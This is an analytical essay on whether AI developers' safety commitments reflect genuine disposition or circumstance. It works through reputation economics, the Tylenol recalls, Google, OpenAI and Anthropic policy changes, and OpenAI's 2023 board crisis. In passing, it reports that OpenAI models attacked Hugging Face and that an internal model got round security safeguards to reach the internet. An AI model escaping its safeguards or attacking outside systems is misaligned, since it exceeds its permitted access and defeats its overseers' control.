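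The firm does better by showing restraint if G is smaller than this. For example, an AI developer could gain $40 million by skipping the last months of testing, and its reputation for care is worth $5 million a year. If d is 0.9, the reputation is worth 5 × 0.9/0.1 = $45 million, so the developer finishes the tests. If d is 0.8, the reputation is worth only 5 × 0.8/0.2 = $20 million, so the developer skips them. The developer finishes the tests only if d is above 8/9, or about 0.89. In the study notes' example, G and v are both 1, so the seller honours trust whenever d is above one half.

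Impatience lowers d, and so does any risk that the reputation will stop mattering. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a rival's breakthrough or a new law will make the developer's reputation worthless. A discount factor of 0.9 then falls to 0.81, the reputation is worth only about $21 million, and the developer skips the tests. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years should probably use a low d. They may also expect G to be enormous if it comes from being first with a much more capable system.

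Suppose the owner plans to leave immediately after the decision. Without a buyer, the owner has no future earnings to lose and takes the $40 million. But if the owner can sell the company's name, a buyer with the same discount factor of 0.9 will pay up to $45 million for it while the reputation is intact, and nothing once it is ruined. Showing restraint can then leave the departing owner up to $5 million better off. Each buyer will face the same choice when they leave. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, stresses that in Kreps's theory the reputation belongs to the firm, not to any individual, and that it works because a series of short-lived owners each have an interest in preserving it.

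This is a surprisingly strong argument for judging the firm, since it predicts steady conduct from people who may share only a wish for a good price. But the firm shows restraint because restraint is more profitable, which is not quite a disposition toward safety. Once the gain from breaking its restraint exceeds the value of its reputation, the firm stops acting as if it cared. If the gain in the example rose from $40 million to $50 million, the restraint would end even though ownership and attitudes had not changed.

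Buyers also have to find out about a breach before they pay. If anyone has only a one-in-two chance of discovering the skipped tests before the sale, the owner risks an expected loss of $22.5 million to gain $40 million. A developer that releases a dangerous model will probably hear about it quickly, but a thin testing programme may go undiscovered for years.

People must also agree on what counts as a breach, and contracts and promises cannot foresee every situation. Kreps thought the purpose of corporate culture was to deal with this problem. He saw culture partly as a principle for handling unforeseen situations and partly as the means of communicating that principle. A developer that has promised never to release a dangerous model may later want to give one to selected partners for defensive work. Unless staff and customers share an understanding of what the promise was for, they cannot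 tell whether the developer has kept it and will find it hard to punish a violation. The shifting meanings that Gioia and his co-authors describe add to the problem, because a developer cannot clearly break a promise whose meaning keeps changing.

Even if all this works, it tells an observer little about who will buy the name. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models a market in which some owners are better than others and customers do not notice when a firm changes hands. Names are always traded in this market, and no equilibrium exists in which only good owners buy good names. A name with an excellent record can be just as attractive to someone who could not have earned it. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) presents a later version in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but the better owners still cannot separate themselves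 from the rest by what they buy.

Other economists have questioned whether the trade improves anyone's behaviour. Filipovich (2000) built several model economies in which it did not, and found that it could make outcomes worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers had a better chance of selling their trademarks when they retired, but could expect to earn less from their reputations while still working. Kreps's model has another equilibrium in which customers never trust anyone because they expect abuse, and according to the study notes the trusting equilibrium is the most fragile.

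Tadelis assumes that customers don't see a firm change owners. This fits a takeover badly, because customers would almost certainly notice the sale of OpenAI or Anthropic. In theory, when customers can see a change of owner and leave if they dislike the results, good owners may well sell to other good owners. His assumption is more realistic for changes inside a company. Outsiders may not know that a different executive now decides when testing is complete, or that the team behind a respected safety report has left. The company's record then continues under the same name, although the people who earned it no longer have any influence.

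### Johnson & Johnson and Tylenol

Business schools use Johnson & Johnson more often than any other company to show that a firm can have a conscience. In 1943, the year before the company first sold shares to the public, Robert Wood Johnson, a son of one of its founders, wrote a one-page statement of its responsibilities called Our Credo. It puts the people who use the products first, then employees, the wider community and finally shareholders. The Credo meets most of the criteria in theories of identity and imprinting, because it makes a claim about the company's central character, was unusual for its time, and was written by a member of the founding family.

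In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. Investigators concluded that the capsules had been poisoned after leaving the factory. Johnson & Johnson first recalled the affected batches, then on October 5 recalled all Tylenol capsules in the United States, about 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million at retail. Within weeks it was selling the capsules again, in packaging that made tampering easier to spot. The chief executive, James Burke, said that the company's Credo had guided the response, and most later accounts agree.

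The recall was costly, but an indifferent management might have done the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reputation is worth nine times its yearly value, so spending $100 million was worthwhile if it saved about $11 million a year. Tylenol's sales were then more than $400 million a year. The brand lost most of its market share after the deaths and had recovered most of it a year later. But this was harder to foresee in 1982, when some advertising experts thought the Tylenol name was finished. A manager who believed them would have had less reason to spend money to save it.

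The recall also does not show whether the disposition belonged to the firm or to its leader. In the 1970s Burke had called senior managers together and challenged them either to live by the Credo or to take it down from the walls. If he needed to do that, the document had little influence by itself. The company's next such crisis came in 1986, when a woman in New York State died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling any non-prescription medicine in capsules. That was another expensive decision in keeping with the Credo, but Burke was still in charge.

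By 2010 the company had changed chief executives twice, and William Weldon had led it for eight years, but the Credo was still in place. On April 30 of that year McNeil Consumer Healthcare, the subsidiary that makes Tylenol, recalled more than 40 liquid medicines for children and infants, about 136 million bottles. Some may have contained too much active ingredient, and others may have contained tiny metal particles. McNeil closed the factory that had made them. It had already recalled other products with a musty smell, and the Food and Drug Administration had criticized it for taking more than a year to deal with customers' complaints. In 2015 McNeil pleaded guilty to a federal charge of selling adulterated medicine and agreed to pay $25 million.

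The handling of the painkiller Motrin is stronger evidence against the company than the number of recalls, because a recall is a safety measure. McNeil learned in 2008 that some packets contained tablets that might not dissolve properly. In 2009 it sent contractors into shops to buy the packets, telling them to act like ordinary customers and not to mention a recall. Weldon later told Congress that the company should not deal with defective products this way.

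Kreps's model can explain the company's behaviour in both 1982 and 2009 without any change in its values. In 1982 the whole country was watching, so the company could save its reputation only by protecting customers very visibly. In 2009, although McNeil had reported the problem with the tablets to the Food and Drug Administration in late 2008, the public did not know about it, and a public recall would have damaged the company's reputation. A valuable reputation gives managers a reason to avoid breaches, but also a reason to hide from customers any that occur.

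If the Motrin episode counts as a missing signal under a new leader, the probabilities used earlier favour by about 3 to 1 the view that the disposition left with Burke over the view that it belonged to the firm. That probably overstates the case against a lasting trait of the firm. The two events were more than 25 years apart, and a trait that lasted half that time would still have been useful to anyone who relied on it. The company also gave its many subsidiaries considerable independence, so the failures at McNeil may be weak evidence about the others.

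The two events also called for different kinds of care. In 1982 the company had to respond generously to a crime someone else had committed. The later problems arose in its own factories, where preventing them meant spending money every year on inspections that customers never see. A company that handles a crisis well can still neglect this routine work. Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did in 2022, is a single visible decision like the 1982 response, while much of the work of making AI systems safe is closer to factory inspection.

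## The view that signals reveal circumstances and nobody's disposition

Kreps's model could explain Johnson & Johnson's generosity in 1982 and its secrecy in 2009 without any change in the company's values. Sceptics can extend that argument to every safety signal an AI company has sent. On their view, companies are cautious when customers reward caution, regulators threaten, rivals are far behind or cash is plentiful, and they stop being cautious when those conditions change. If they are right, no person's or group's character explains a delay, because almost anyone in the same position would have delayed.

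In the earlier example of a $100 million delay, a developer indifferent to risk released its model when a reputation for caution was worth $60 million and waited when it was worth $120 million. An observer who saw the release one year and the delay the next might conclude that the developer had become more responsible, although only the value of that reputation had changed.

### Paying for safety without caring about it

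In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole distinguish three reasons a company might do more for society than the law requires. It may expect good conduct to raise its profits in the long run. It may be acting for customers, investors or employees who are willing to accept higher prices, lower returns or lower wages in exchange for good conduct. Or its managers and directors may be spending the shareholders' money on their own causes.

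Only spending on insiders' own causes reveals the character of the people in charge. If a developer delays a model because banks won't buy from a reckless supplier, the delay is evidence of what banks require from suppliers. An outsider who sees only the delay cannot tell whether it came from customers' demands or insiders' convictions, and the company has every reason to say it acted on principle in either case.

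In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes a similar process with approval, writing that Anthropic uses "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. When recruits join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a rival that adopts the practice is responding to the labour market. The better his strategy works, the more companies adopt these practices and the less the practices distinguish careful developers from the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that recruits may cite a practice to show that they fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters.

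Laws can make a signal uninformative too. No law required Anthropic to publish its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks, so publishing one is now mostly evidence that a company obeys the law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can also fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That gives every company a reason to promise less, though a weak one for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

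### Character and situation in international crises

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a country's conduct in one crisis reveals its character. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that observers attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. They call an adversary resolute when it stands firm, but when it backs down, they credit the pressure they put on it and expect it to stand firm next time. Mercer found support for this in the crises over Morocco and Bosnia before the First World War.

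If observers of AI companies think the same way, campaigners who want a slowdown will attribute a delay to outside pressure and a broken promise to bad character. Investors who want faster releases will do the reverse. A company would then find it very hard to earn a reputation for caution among the people who most want caution, however much it spent. But Mercer's theory is about what observers believe, and they may be wrong to dismiss a delay as a response to pressure.

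Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side now has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and that they pay little attention to the other side's record of following through. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over the status of West Berlin and let them pass. Press found that American and British officials kept taking his threats seriously despite this record, because Soviet military power was growing.

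An observer who followed Press would ignore the Claude delay of 2022 and ask how much Anthropic would lose from a delay now. That would depend on how many months ahead of its rivals it was, how much cash it had and whether its customers would wait. This approach is sensible for anyone who has those facts. Governments in a crisis have intelligence services to estimate each other's forces, but outsiders rarely know how close a company's rivals are to matching its next model, so its past conduct may be the best evidence they have.

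### Google's pledge on weapons

The best evidence for the situational view comes from companies that reversed a policy while the same people stayed in charge, because a fixed trait of the leader or the firm cannot by itself explain the change.

Google's 2018 AI principles, which followed the staff revolt over Project Maven, listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance among the applications it would not pursue. The principles that replaced them in February 2025 contain no such list. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and due diligence to keep the technology in line with, among other things, international law and human rights. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and called for companies and governments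 with democratic values to work together on national security.

Sundar Pichai was chief executive both times. Hassabis's part in the change is more striking because, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he got Google to promise not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. By early 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some defence work, so keeping Google's pledge would mostly have left that business to its rivals.

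Hassabis may have kept his values but changed his mind about the facts, such as what would happen if democracies fell behind. Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere change of mind from a convenient one, and they have more reason to be suspicious when the new belief is profitable.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under this framework, the company could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if it rated that risk "high" or lower. The framework made no exception for rivals' actions.

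In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now adjust its own. OpenAI argued that such a release could greatly increase the risk to the world and limit how much its safeguards could reduce it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause despite these conditions.

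The clause gives OpenAI an option but does not itself lower any safeguard, so it is weaker evidence than Google's reversal. The framework also brings in competition less conspicuously. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, considers the risk from rivals' models whenever it judges whether a safeguard is sufficient. If every company reasons this way, each can cite the least careful of the others, and standards may fall everywhere even though no one wanted them to. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about several developers' frameworks.

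OpenAI has also become stricter under the same chief executive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company was rewriting the framework again and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability, which meant stronger safeguards. Sam Altman faced more competition in 2025 and an embarrassing security failure in 2026. These circumstances explain the change more simply than a growing concern for safety would, though his concern may have grown.

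### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original promise was more demanding. Its 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

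Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote that February, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's commitment to pause now applies in only two cases. The company will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment requires it to wait if the race is close and some rivals are careless.

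Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in a post explaining it: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the strictest requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone. In the policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

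The post also contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. These mainly guard against people with modest expertise using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It chose to rewrite the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the cost might have been prohibitive. Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic kept the promise and when it withdrew it.

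Not every later revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. That month, the company also clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it to.

Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's explanation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where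 American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The circumstances in November could also explain the delay. Anthropic could afford to wait. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. OpenAI had already lost time by delaying the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors were rewarding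 the delay, even a management indifferent to safety would have wanted it.

The share price is poor evidence of such a reward, though. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and investors may have been buying for that reason.

The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. But Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. That is harder to explain as a normal part of the training cycle.

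By Bayes' rule, a signal reveals little about disposition when outside pressure is strong. If 70% of indifferent developers in Anthropic's position would have announced a delay, instead of the 20% assumed earlier, the probability of a safety disposition rises only from 0.3 to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.49), or about 0.33. An observer who shares the sceptics' view of November should therefore hardly update.

### Differences between companies under similar pressure

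If circumstances explained everything, companies in the same circumstances would behave alike. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 offer a rough test. The companies signed the same promises, with small differences in scope, and the government neither monitored nor punished them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on eight commitments, divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%.

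Much of this range probably has little to do with character. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the top six places with at least 60% each. That minimum and OpenAI's score imply an average of at least 64% for the six and at most about 47% for the other ten. The six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all of them develop large models and face close public attention. Several of the others mainly sell chips or business software. Apple had signed only five months before the evidence was collected. Some promises also fit some companies poorly. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and some of those 11 largely do not develop models.

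The six still differ by up to 23 percentage points, and disposition may explain some of that gap. But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a careful company that kept its security practices secret would have scored badly. The ranking also depends on the measure. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The two rankings have different companies in first place, so they don't establish which company cares most about safety, if they differ in this at all.

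The situational view does not easily explain one result from the frameworks study. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. At least one competitor had made each of those commitments, so competition alone does not explain why the others had not. Some may have had less money or less dangerous models, but companies still seem to have had more choice than their explanations suggest.

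### Dispositions with limits

The reversals count against anyone who thinks that a careful company will pay any price for safety. They count much less against a disposition with a limit. Let C be the sales that a developer loses by waiting, R the value of the reputation it gains, and w the most it would pay to avoid the risk. It waits if:

w ≥ C − R

C and R describe a developer's circumstances, and w describes its disposition. The earlier developer with a w of $50 million waits when the net cost of waiting is $40 million. If public interest fades and R falls from $60 million to $30 million, the net cost rises to $70 million and the developer releases, although its attitude to risk has not changed.

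An observer who could measure the costs could therefore infer from the delay that w is at least $40 million, and from the release that it is below $70 million. The situational view holds, in effect, that w is zero, so a single delay at a net cost is enough to refute it. But if R was larger than C, the delay reveals nothing about w.

Mowshowitz's assessment of Anthropic fits a disposition with a limit. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act. Amodei claims that it has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points". Both can be right if Anthropic's w is positive but larger sacrifices exceed it.

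### Dispositions that depend on rivals

A leader may also be willing to make a sacrifice only if competitors do. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, defended Anthropic's conduct this way. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they develop it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 points, so they continue, even though they regard a 20% chance of disaster as terrible.

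Suppose also that the chance would be 90% if everyone slowed down, and let q be the probability that rivals follow when Anthropic slows. Slowing is then better if:

0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

Leaders would slow down if they thought the chance of being followed, q, was above two-thirds. The same leaders would race if they put q at one half and slow down if they put it at three-quarters, even though they cared about safety equally in both cases.

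This argument depends heavily on the leaders' belief that they are safer than their rivals. If two companies both believe this, both will race, and at least one is wrong. The belief also justifies what a company that wanted only money and power would do anyway. Jacob Coxon made much the same complaint when resigning from Anthropic.

Companies with and without a conditional disposition can make the same statements, so an observer has to look for a situation in which they would act differently:

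| Situation | Indifferent developer | Developer that waits only if rivals do | Developer that waits regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting pays for itself | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Waiting has a net cost, and rivals wait too | Releases | Waits | Waits |
| Waiting has a net cost, and rivals race | Releases | Releases | Waits |

A developer with a conditional disposition to hold back acts differently from one with no such disposition only when rivals are holding back and it would still, on balance, lose by waiting. An indifferent developer would then use the opening to get ahead. This situation is rare, and it is hard to recognize because a rival's delay also changes how much a developer loses by waiting. If OpenAI's problems in September made Anthropic less afraid of losing customers, Anthropic may have given up little by delaying in November, and the delay would reveal little about its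 disposition.

The company also has to decide whether its condition has been met. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. An indifferent developer could use that uncertainty for years as an excuse not to slow down, but a developer that really wanted to slow down with the others would have reason to reduce the uncertainty. It could state in advance what evidence it would accept, let outsiders verify its own conduct, and support rules that would bind all developers, including itself.

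Amodei's November essay partly supports this view. He wants a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference between the two periods roughly indicates how far its restraint depends on others. Anthropic risks little by calling for the law until legislators take it up, and then its private lobbying would be better evidence than the essay.

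Anthropic's next decision about the delay may be more informative. It has said that it could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If OpenAI is verifiably holding back at that point and investors have begun to punish Anthropic for waiting, an extension would be good evidence against indifference. In the same circumstances, starting training without showing that it had met its own standard would be evidence against even a conditional disposition.

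## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 as a test

OpenAI's leaders, directors, staff and investors fought in public for five days in November 2023, and lawyers later questioned most of the participants under oath in Elon Musk's suit against the company. The testimony shows fairly clearly who had power at OpenAI, but less clearly who cared about safety, partly because the participants still disagree about whether safety was the issue.

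### The five days

Six people sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Three worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of CSET. None of these three owned shares in OpenAI.

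Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When he raised them with the outside directors, they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, he said in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

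On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman. They told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news from Murati only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The board told Altman at noon on Friday and published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he left the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few other researchers resigned that night.

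By Saturday investors were trying to bring Altman back. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected press reports that the investors planned to threaten lawsuits and to ask Microsoft to withhold computing power. Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. The remaining directors also talked with Anthropic about a merger at some point after the dismissal, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony that 97.9 WEVE reported.

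On Sunday Murati and other executives pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened to join them there. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. The signatories demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

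The two sides reached a settlement on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive but without a board seat, and Brockman returned with him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer and that a committee would oversee a review of the events. Altman added that OpenAI had lost no employees.

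### Whether it was a dispute about safety

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff the day after Sam Altman's dismissal that it had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety practices. Emmett Shear wrote after taking over as interim chief executive that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But neither man had taken part in the decision.

The law firm WilmerHale made the most thorough inquiry. The new board hired it in December 2023, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board removed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's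 conduct "did not mandate removal".

This review warrants some caution because Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and Altman had proposed both as directors during the negotiations. OpenAI released only the summary, and a New Yorker investigation described by Tech Brew found that the inquiry never produced a written report. Mowshowitz, commenting on the same investigation in *OpenAI #16*, complains that the inquiry looked narrowly for possible crimes. But the summary is partly favourable to the old board. WilmerHale found that the statement about Altman's lack of candour had accurately described the old board's reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

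The former directors have since given their reasons under oath. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published an extract from McCauley's deposition in which she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Several involve a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release.

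| Incident | About safety review or expertise? | What other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| The board failed to add independent directors, including an AI safety expert | Yes | Toner said Altman dragged his feet and mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups |
| Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Yes | Toner later learned that it had approved only one |
| Altman did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped the safety board | Yes | Microsoft had carried out the test |
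| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Partly | Altman called it a research preview of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months |
| Altman said McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | No | McCauley called this a misrepresentation |
| Altman said the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Yes | Sutskever did not know whether the model had in fact gone through review |

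Some of the directors' other complaints were unrelated to safety. Altman had not told them that he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey. Toner also objected to his idea of giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, whom Altman expected to return to the board afterwards.

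Altman denies trying to deceive the board and attributes the trouble to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony against him has weaknesses. Toner and McCauley have an interest in defending a decision that went badly for them, and Musk, whose lawyers gathered much of the evidence, owns a rival AI company. The court ruled against Musk, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics* noted, but his case concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, not whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

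WilmerHale's conclusion and the directors' testimony can both be true. A director may lose confidence in the person who reports on safety reviews without thinking that any particular product is dangerous, just as an auditor may resign over documents that managers hid without thinking that the company is insolvent. McCauley's testimony supports this interpretation. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

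The crisis was therefore mainly a dispute about oversight, and at least some of the directors cared about oversight because of safety. Nobody was trying to stop the release of a model. The dismissal is good evidence that four directors wanted to be able to supervise Altman, but only indirect evidence that they would have given up revenue to reduce a risk.

### The quarrel over Toner's report

A less flattering explanation is that the directors were fighting over their own seats. *Decoding Intentions*, the report Toner co-wrote for CSET, appeared the month before the dismissal and compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and testified that he had supported her leaving at one point.

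The board dismissed Altman with four votes out of six, so if an ally of his had taken Toner's seat, his opponents would have been one vote short of a majority. The outside directors had some reason to fear such a move, because in April 2023 Altman had proposed that D'Angelo step down. Altman cited a conflict of interest, since D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to chatbots, and Brockman said that having a customer on the board caused confusion among staff. Toner thought they were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

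The quarrel may explain why the board acted so quickly, but it does not explain the dismissal itself well. Sutskever had been worried for about a year, and some of the incidents McCauley confirmed dated from 2022. Sutskever also voted to dismiss Altman even though he disliked the report.

The report was itself a costly signal, since Toner risked her seat by publishing a comparison that embarrassed her company. But it reveals her disposition, not the board's, because at least one other director was willing to remove her over it.

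### Legal control and effective control

WilmerHale confirmed that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. Investors had also accepted in writing that OpenAI's charter came before their financial interests (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). But the directors gave way within five days. This is the strongest evidence against treating a safety signal as a guide to what a board will enforce, since a board can have the formal power to act and still be unable to use it.

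The directors could have kept their seats and let the staff leave. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. If she meant it, she was prepared to accept the loss of the whole company, a far larger sacrifice than any delayed release. The other outside directors may have felt differently, and none of them owned shares that would have become worthless.

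Lightcap estimated during the crisis that buying out OpenAI's employees would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them, which put his holding at about $4 billion. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Sutskever had a financial stake, and only he signed the staff letter. He testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity and that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. The two motives are hard to separate, even for the person who has them. The outside directors had needed his vote for a majority, so the board's apparent disposition depended on one employee.

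Defenders of the structural view can reply that this board handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that it acted hurriedly, without warning important parties or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. They chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman to stay, and had no explanation ready for the staff. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. A board that had prepared its case and could publish it might have kept enough researchers to survive.

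The old board's defeat was also only partial. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman did not regain his until March 2024, after the review. The nonprofit kept legal control of the business, and the attorneys general preserved that control when OpenAI later tried to end it.

Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board, but its influence was obvious. While negotiating the settlement, Altman asked Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, for their views on possible directors. They rejected some, and Scott gave one name a "Strong strong no." Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too risky, but Altman accepted him anyway.

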